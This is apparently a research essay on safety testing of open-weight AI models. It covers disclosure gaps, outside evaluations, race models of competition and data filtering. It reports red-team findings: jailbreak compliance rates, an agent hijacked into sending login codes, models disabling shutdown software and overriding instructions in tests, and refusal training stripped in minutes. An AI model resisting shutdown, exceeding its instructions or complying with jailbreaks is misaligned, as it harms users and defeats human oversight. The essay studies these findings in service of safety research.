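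Chinese companies almost certainly do some testing that the public never sees. The institute's guide to Chinese law for its reviewers says that binding national rules require security assessments before deployment, and a national standard supplies the method. But a company can complete every required check without testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, because the same guide states that no binding national rule or standard explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. SemiAnalysis likewise found that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

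Official testers in China do not always publish results for every topic in their benchmarks either. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has a safety benchmark whose topics include a model's "appeal for power". Its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported results only for hallucination (stating false things as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT may have run the other tests without publishing the results, or it may not have run them that quarter. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a round of safety assessments in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

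According to Asia Financial, the institute's December 2025 edition rated Chinese companies as having a stronger baseline than Western companies on some other indicators of accountability, because Chinese rules require them to label AI-generated content and report incidents. Content labels do not help anyone judge how well a downloaded model can hack, though.

The experts had enough material on the top companies to judge the testing itself, and they were not very impressed. None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These controlled experiments measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm, and they can reveal problems that a question-and-answer benchmark misses. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The experts credited OpenAI with the broadest set of tests, but the company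 disclosed that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered outside testers payment, which the experts saw as a limit on the testers' independence.

Closed-model companies therefore publish much more but still fall short of adequate. Published commitments can also change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated as the main news the July edition's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous levels.

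### Missing, thin and late reports

A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, can run to several hundred pages or contain almost no information. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared companies' reports on dangerous-capability testing. Anthropic had published 29 pages on how Claude 4 behaved, plus a separate 25-page report on its safeguards against weapons misuse. Another company's 17-page model card had eight pages on frontier risks and half a page on outside testing. A third company had released a 22-page technical report with no content on safety evaluations. Page counts are a crude measure, since a long report can describe poor tests, but readers cannot evaluate tests that a report omits.

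Meta's card for Llama 4, an American open-weight model, is an intermediate case. It mentions targeted evaluations of whether the model could help malicious people plan or carry out attacks with certain kinds of weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), the card discloses neither the methods nor the scope of those tests. If SemiAnalysis had included Meta, it would probably have excluded this as a general claim. Another developer in the same comparison at least named its benchmarks for biological and chemical knowledge, so an outside laboratory could rerun them and check the scores.

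Meta's card is some evidence that testing took place. The system card for DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned no pre-release safety tests, so it is unclear from the card whether there were any. Transformer criticised the omission, although it thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It argued that developers should test anyway, because some later model will be capable enough, and the developer needs to find out before publishing the weights. That seems right, and it also means that a missing report is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

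Late publication is a bigger problem for open weights than for closed models, because the developer can no longer fix the copies that people have downloaded. SemiAnalysis's figure of 22 late results out of 31 suggests that lateness is common among the Chinese models with any published result. It does not show whether the companies had the results at launch and published them late, or ran the tests only after launch.

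### What outsiders found after release

Outside tests can show how a released model behaves, which disclosure counts cannot. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results.

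According to TechRepublic, CAISI used publicly known jailbreak prompts to ask for phishing material, malware instructions and other prohibited content. The DeepSeek models complied in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack the models when they worked as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37 percent of these tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

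Openness alone does not seem to explain the gap. gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and if CAISI included it in the jailbreak comparison, as TechRepublic's account implies, it refused far more often than DeepSeek's models did. Since an attacker can train those refusals away, the result mostly applies to people who use a model without modifying it. DeepSeek's models were also less capable, which makes their compliance less worrying. V3.1 solved 40 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74 percent.

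CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used its findings to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers might reasonably want other evidence, and DeepSeek's own technical papers provide some. They report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* DeepSeek had therefore tested for this weakness and published an unflattering result, so the complaint against it, at least on jailbreaks, is that it did not do enough.

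Developers that disclose little can still release models with strong safeguards. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Holistic AI, a commercial vendor, tested a range of models and found that MiniMax M2 gave safe responses more than 99 percent of the time and resisted every jailbreak attempt, about as well as Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.5. MiniMax is one of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's review, which as a group publish very little. Holistic AI also put DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks at 87 percent. This differs sharply from CAISI's figures, but the two organisations used different prompts and probably tested different DeepSeek models.

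In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, working as an agent, would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun ran its tests through DeepSeek's public programming interface between 4 and 25 October. The testing began before the model's release on 17 October, perhaps because Fangcun also tested earlier V4 models for comparison.

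The new model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The researchers attributed this to a drive to finish the job, which could still override caution.

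The fall from 39 to 2 percent is encouraging because it suggests that the model usually obeys plain instructions. But an operator has to think of giving the instruction, and the memory test suggests that even a plain instruction sometimes fails. Concordia AI got a result of 40 percent on a similar test of V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the close match with Fangcun's 39 percent may be a coincidence, but it makes it less likely that Fangcun's result came from one oddly designed scenario.

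Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so its behaviour might not fully reflect normal use. It is unclear how this affected the results, because a model that spots a test might behave better than usual or might treat the artificial scenario as a game with no real stakes. The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would resist shutdown in real use, but it does show that the model can resist without anyone asking it to.

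Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, also warned against treating the findings as specific to DeepSeek and described them as common problems of large models, according to *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Dong Yinpeng, the company's chief scientist, argued that training alone cannot make such systems safe and that someone must also monitor them while they run. Whoever runs a downloaded model has to do that monitoring.

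Fangcun's results also came after the model was already very widely used. In the week after its release, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, where it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that AI systems read and write. Fangcun did assess Tencent's Hy4 before that model's release.

### How anyone could tell that a company had not tested

Showing that a company skipped safety tests is much harder than showing that it published no results. A bad result in outside tests does not show that the company skipped its own, because it may have seen the same result and released the model anyway. Direct evidence would have to come from the company's records, from an auditor or regulator with access to them, or from staff.

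Staff may be the most likely source of information about testing, but they are in a weak position at many of these companies. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared some details or related procedures. The reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported whistleblowers or retaliation. That absence could mean that the companies are well run or that their employees have no safe way to complain.

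Without inside evidence, outsiders can sometimes infer whether a developer's testing was adequate from how easy a flaw is to find. CAISI used publicly available jailbreak prompts, and they worked almost every time. Even a basic safety test before release should reveal that, so the developer either did not run one or released the model despite the result, and its testing was inadequate in both cases. This inference works only for cheap, obvious tests. It does not work for a model's ability to assist with a biological weapon, because a proper evaluation takes specialists and money, and few outsiders could repeat it to find what the developer missed.

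## Whether competition shortens safety testing

An outsider can find that a developer tested a model too little without knowing why. Critics usually blame competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out the usual argument: one company cuts its safety testing to launch sooner, the others feel pressure to do the same, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would prefer, with little change in who is ahead. The argument needs an extra step for open-weight models, because it is not obvious why a developer would rush to release a product it gives away.

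### Why a company gives its weights away

Competition for adoption is one reason a developer may shorten safety testing. Programmers who build on a model write tools for it and train their own versions, and switching later takes time, so a company wants its model to be the best available when they choose. Lately no open-weight model has held that position for long. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks in the summer of 2026. If a developer expects its model to lead for six weeks, three more weeks of testing would cut that lead in half.

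Publishing weights also helps a company that is behind. It cannot charge the leader's prices, so it loses less revenue by charging nothing, and a strong free model can win it attention from users, engineers and investors, though how much depends on what else is available when it is released. OpenAI's return to open weights may have been partly a response to DeepSeek, a rival that had done this well. At the end of January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an online exchange quoted by Willison that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open release. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority. Six months later OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept its most valuable technology closed, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

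A company that earns its money elsewhere can gain when AI models become cheap. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away, while a company that sells access to a similar closed model may have to cut its prices. An opinion piece in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. If a free model is released after a rival has moved on to a better one, it undercuts only the rival's older product.

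Chip makers and hosting companies profit from any popular open model, whoever made it, so they care more about having many releases than about one launch date. A developer that sells hosting for its own model can have a reason to wait, because it is the only seller until it publishes the weights and other hosts can undercut it. It could use that time for safety tests at little commercial cost.

National policy also gives companies a political reason to release models quickly. Microsoft's open letter presented open weights as a matter of American leadership, and officials who want the world to build on their own country's models will favour a company that publishes before its foreign rivals. That favour may help the company when the government considers restrictions.

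### Who pays for delay and who pays for harm

A developer that delays a release for more testing loses users and revenue, but if someone uses the model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality, and it gives a developer a reason to test too little even without competitors.

The example below uses invented numbers to separate the two causes. In it, each extra week of testing prevents less harm than the week before, and the developer bears a tenth of any harm, through lawsuits or lost reputation.

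| Week of testing | Expected harm avoided | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $20 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 4 | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| 5 | $2.5 million | $0.25 million |

Suppose each week of delay costs the developer $3 million and costs the public about the same, because people wait longer for a useful model. The public would be best off with four weeks of testing, but the developer stops after one because a second week would save it only $2 million.

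Suppose a rival is about to launch, and each week of delay costs the developer $6 million because some users will switch to the rival permanently. The developer then doesn't test at all. Four weeks of testing would still be best for the public, because the rival gains most of what the developer loses. So competition removed one week of testing, and the developer would have skipped the other three even without a rival. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would test for three weeks even with the rival about to launch.

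A developer that cuts safety testing short can do some of the missed testing after launch if its model is closed, because it can still fix or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights openly, it cannot change or recall the copies others have downloaded.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar division in a formal model, splitting the reason to race into discounting (valuing early rewards above later ones), the hazard externality, and the contest part (the gain from beating a rival). Reducing competition would mainly affect the contest part, while making developers liable for harm would address the externality.

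Tsoy (2026) finds in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* that competition can also improve safety. Tsoy models a market in which one company provides an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The businesses pay when the chatbot gives bad advice. Competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because the fees it collects do not fully reward it for making the system safer.

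Tsoy's model covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and it describes a provider that sells access. The developer of an open-weight model collects no fee from people who run the model themselves, so it probably has even less reason to pay for their safety, unless a good reputation brings it more users. Competition among those users doesn't protect against deliberate misuse either, because a criminal who downloads a model wants help from it rather than the good behavior a travel agency wants from its chatbot.

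### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

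A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its level in equilibrium follows in four steps:

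1. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its project then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *d*, and that is also its expected value.
2. If the second team holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*. The second team's expected value is *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The second team holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
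4. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's value if it holds back | Second team's value if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
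| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each row shows the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. If the leader at an enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level of 0.4. Winning would be worth 0.4 to the second team and holding back only 0.3, so it would cut its precautions and take the lead. A bigger lead raises the leader's safety as much as a friendlier rival does. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8.

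The paper also finds that more information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of disaster is one half if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and two thirds if both teams know both. With five teams, these probabilities rise to four fifths and five sixths, respectively.

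In a later model, however, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). This is compatible with the earlier result that, in a single race, a team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close. But when firms try to slow down together over a long period, each needs to see whether the other is also slowing down.

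### Where open release differs from the model

The model understates the problem in one respect, because it leaves out the harm that a developer causes to others but does not suffer itself. In the model, the winner loses everything in a disaster, so a team without rivals would choose complete safety. But a company whose open-weight AI model helps a criminal usually stays in business, so it might test too little even if it had no competitors.

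The race model also has only one prize, whereas open-weight developers compete for the top position every few weeks and the runner-up still gets users. Missing one launch is therefore less serious than losing the race in the model, but the pressure returns with the next launch. These developers also mostly trail the closed frontier, so they are not racing to build the first powerful AI.

Enmity is hard to estimate. Rivals can study an open model and build on it, as many Chinese laboratories did with Llama, so one company's release partly helps the others, which should reduce enmity. Competition between countries probably increases it, at least among the politicians who praise or restrict the companies.

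Safety in the model also differs from safety in practice. In the model, a team chooses how likely its project is to succeed. A real safety test only provides information, and it prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. The harm from an open release also depends on what other people do with the weights.

But in the model, the winner's choice is final, which fits open weights better than closed models. Its main prediction is that developers take fewer precautions when leads are small, and leads among open-weight developers have been very small.

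*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this prediction some support. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, as well as a taste for risk. The game was simplified, though, and companies may act differently because they have lawyers, safety teams and time to think.

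### Evidence that competition reduces testing

The most direct report came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety-testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this "reckless".

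Accounts of the report attribute the change to competition but name different competitors. City AM lists Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) points to open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. If TechBriefly is right, open releases can lead companies with closed models to shorten their testing.

All four accounts rest on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Testing time is an imperfect measure of how thorough testing is. A small update needs less work than GPT-4 did, and automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks. But automation would not explain why testers described the work as less thorough. The report is good evidence that testing at OpenAI became more hurried, and somewhat weaker evidence of why.

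Companies have also written competition into their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause for cases in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may then adjust its own requirements if it does four things:

- confirms that the risk landscape has really changed
- says publicly that it is making an adjustment
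- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- still keeps its safeguards at a more protective level.

These are sensible limits, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of them. An open-weight release would be an obvious trigger, because it comes without service-layer safeguards. One company's hasty release could then lead another to loosen its rules. The Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and by August the company was preparing a new version.

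Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

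The current rules, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), make its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
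| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Under the first promise, Anthropic's caution lasts as long as its lead, which closely resembles the race model. The table has no promise for a close race against a careless competitor, where safety is lowest in the race model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

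This is stronger evidence about motive than the newspaper report, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason. But a company may find it convenient to blame its rivals when it drops a promise that would have cost it money. The change also affects what Anthropic does after a worrying result more than whether it tests. The policy still requires regular risk reports, whatever other companies do.

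DeepSeek's tier rule for open weights also depends on rivals, because a model faces lighter conditions once a competitor publishes a stronger one. DeepSeek's thresholds change automatically, whereas OpenAI has to announce an adjustment. A company that publishes first has to meet the stricter conditions, but it may avoid them by waiting for a rival to go first. This might slow individual launches, but each release makes the next one easier to approve.

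In September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He said some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace. Two competing chief executives apparently think that AI development moves too fast when each company sets its own pace. Both would also gain if slower, more expensive development kept smaller companies out, which is the American Conservative's objection to the plan.

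### Evidence that companies wait anyway

The best counterexample is OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model. On 11 July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would not publish the model the following week as planned, because it needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. One reason he gave was that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the research, likewise said that OpenAI could not deprecate this model (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

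OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks late. Moonshot had introduced Kimi K2 in the week OpenAI announced the delay, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, so OpenAI waited while a direct competitor drew attention. OpenAI's worst-case study compares gpt-oss with Kimi K2, so OpenAI must have done at least that part of the testing after Kimi K2's launch.

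The delay may also have had other causes. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June, and Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that Altman attributed that delay to an unexpected and "quite amazing" research result. A company that suddenly faces a stronger rival might also want time to improve its product. Still, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the later delay and then published an unusually detailed study.

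There were more delays in 2026. By mid-August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger internal model outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A few days later OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns from its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

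On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei described the delays as "costly".

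TechTrenches' newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* was skeptical of the announcement, pointing out that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and the company had released two updated models ten days before that debut. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news spread, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for another reason.

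The same newsletter also gives a reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The delay was therefore probably real, and Anthropic expected such delays to hurt its competitive position.

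Only months earlier, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic then slowed down for six weeks without that help. The delay is consistent with the race model, which predicts that a company with a lead will use some of it for safety. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks would use up at most about a quarter of it. A long delay by a company with almost no lead would be hard to explain with the race model.

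Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. He also argues that Anthropic's strategy pushes rivals both to adopt its safety practices and to build powerful AI sooner. Competition for recruits could plausibly spread practices they can see, such as publishing a safety report, but it is less likely to reward a long test that nobody outside the company hears about.

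### What carries over to open weights

OpenAI's three-week delay in 2025 is the only clear case above of a company postponing an open-weight release for tests. A later section covers another, Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3. The remaining evidence concerns companies' decisions about when to train or sell closed models, and some of it applies only loosely.

Open-weight developers also face pressure to launch early, and it may be stronger for them. A closed-model company with a few months' lead can wait without losing its position, whereas the best open-weight model may have competitors only weeks behind. Unlike a closed-model company, though, an open-weight developer can host the model first and publish the weights later, which lets it earn money and gain users while it continues to test.

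The 2026 pauses are weak evidence of how an open-weight developer would behave when the danger lies in other people's use of its model. Several followed incidents in which AI agents attacked other organisations during the developer's own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily blame anyone else, so much of the harm fell on them, as bad publicity and lost trust. On an externality argument, we would expect caution in that situation. But when somebody downloads an open model and uses it for an attack, investigators may never find out which model it was, and the developer may face no consequences.

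Delaying training is also different from testing a finished model. Anthropic used its six weeks mainly to secure its systems and improve its training methods. A laboratory that starts training a model late may feel more pressure to shorten the tests at the end.

Competition can't be a complete explanation, because companies with much the same rivals behave differently. Tencent had two outside companies assess Hy4 before it published the weights, while SemiAnalysis found no published safety result for most Chinese releases. Part of the difference must come from something else, such as management, money or how seriously a company takes the risk.

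### Other explanations for thin testing

Cost is the simplest alternative explanation to competition. Testing a model by training a copy of it to cause harm takes computing power and specialists, and a small laboratory may not have enough of either. But Alibaba and Meta, which both got poor grades for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, could afford more testing, so cost would limit their testing only if they gave other spending priority. Cost and competition also overlap, because computing power that a company uses for tests is not available for its next model.

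Some developers may not know how to test well, because the science is young. More frequent testing isn't always better. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because its teams had been running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones to meet the shorter deadline. An outsider who counted assessments might have concluded that Anthropic was testing less because of competition.

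A developer may also think its model is harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in the same month as the Financial Times report, stated that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A company that believes this will see little reason to spend months on tests. This belief was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now. It can also persist when it is wrong, because a company that tests less thoroughly is less likely to discover the mistake.

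These explanations make different predictions about a company's internal records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Competition | Planned testing time shrinks when a rival announces a launch, and grows with the company's lead |
| Harm falls on others | Testing stays short even without a close rival, and increases when the company becomes liable |
| Cost | Testing follows the budget, and the company does more when someone else pays |
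| Weak evaluation skills | Testers have enough time but miss flaws that outside experts find with the same access |
| Disbelief in the risk | The company tests hard where it expects danger and lightly elsewhere, whatever its rivals are doing |

The most useful record would be a dated history of each release, showing which tests the company planned, which it dropped, the original launch date, and when managers learned of a rival's plans. If a company repeatedly dropped tests soon after learning of a rival's launch, it would be hard to deny that competition was a cause. The other explanations would look more likely if the company had never planned the tests.

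Companies rarely publish such records, but outside evaluators working inside the companies could see them. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are mainly closed, have promised evaluators access similar to that of employees, although thezvi reports that both have given somewhat less. For open-weight developers, outsiders could start by measuring the time between a model's first hosted release and the publication of its weights, which is cruder but needs no inside access. If that gap regularly narrows when a rival is about to publish, competition is probably shortening the time available for tests.

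## Which safeguards survive download

Refusal training built into a model will not contain a danger that the developer's tests missed, because anyone can remove it quickly and cheaply. In a May 2026 test, the Financial Times stripped it from a Meta model in under ten minutes without special hardware, and the maker of one removal tool claimed more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

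Researchers have therefore looked for protections that last after download. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it, or train a finished model to withstand later changes.

### Filtering the training data

A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. This is the argument of a blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models, tested the idea together with the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford. In the full paper, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that is close to what a weapon maker would need but harmless enough to study. Their filter worked like this:

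1. A language model read 24,453 documents on such biology and listed the telltale terms in them, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents had fewer than two and stayed in without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
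4. Documents above a set score came out of the training data, and the others went back in.

The classifier should let through a leaflet on hospital hygiene, for example, even if it mentions pathogens several times. The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. A strong filter removed every document that the keyword search caught, about 8 percent of the main training data, without using the classifier. A weaker filter used the classifier in the last stage of training, which roughly halved the share of documents removed at that stage.

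O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. A model can score 46 percent on it by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general knowledge tests did not measurably drop.

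The team also simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best protections developers add after training.

That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps isn't many. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and anyone who can run it for that long can continue at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text. Making the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous text would be harder to put together. A government laboratory with its own experts would find this easier than a lone amateur.

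Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document needs the model less. This is true for a single fact, but a capable model could still help by combining many documents into a plan.

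It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger models. The models in the study were weak for their size and were not trained as chatbots. A commenter in an online discussion of the work objected that a truly intelligent model could infer the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it knew. In the same discussion, O'Brien wrote that the good results were hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and called for more open research.

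The gpt-oss models give some reason to doubt that filtering training data still works after download. OpenAI had removed dangerous material from their training data, according to The Irish Times, yet the copy that OpenAI fine-tuned to simulate malicious use scored above human experts on written questions about biological threats. That copy had also trained with a web browser, which may have raised its score. EleutherAI complained that no developer that reported filtering had described its method, and a more thorough filter might have held up better.

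*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a later study, gives some support to the idea that filtering works at larger scale. It tested removing individual tokens, which takes out less useful text than dropping whole documents. With medicine as the subject to forget, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much training to become as good at medicine as one trained on unfiltered data. The effect was stronger in larger models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, some 1,500 times as many as this model, and the trend may not continue that far. The factor of 7,000 also describes training on filtered data, whereas an attacker would use unfiltered data.

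Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could make a model "naive", so that it fails to detect when someone is using it for harm. A developer that relies on filtering may then need stronger service-layer safeguards for its hosted version.

### Training a model to resist tampering

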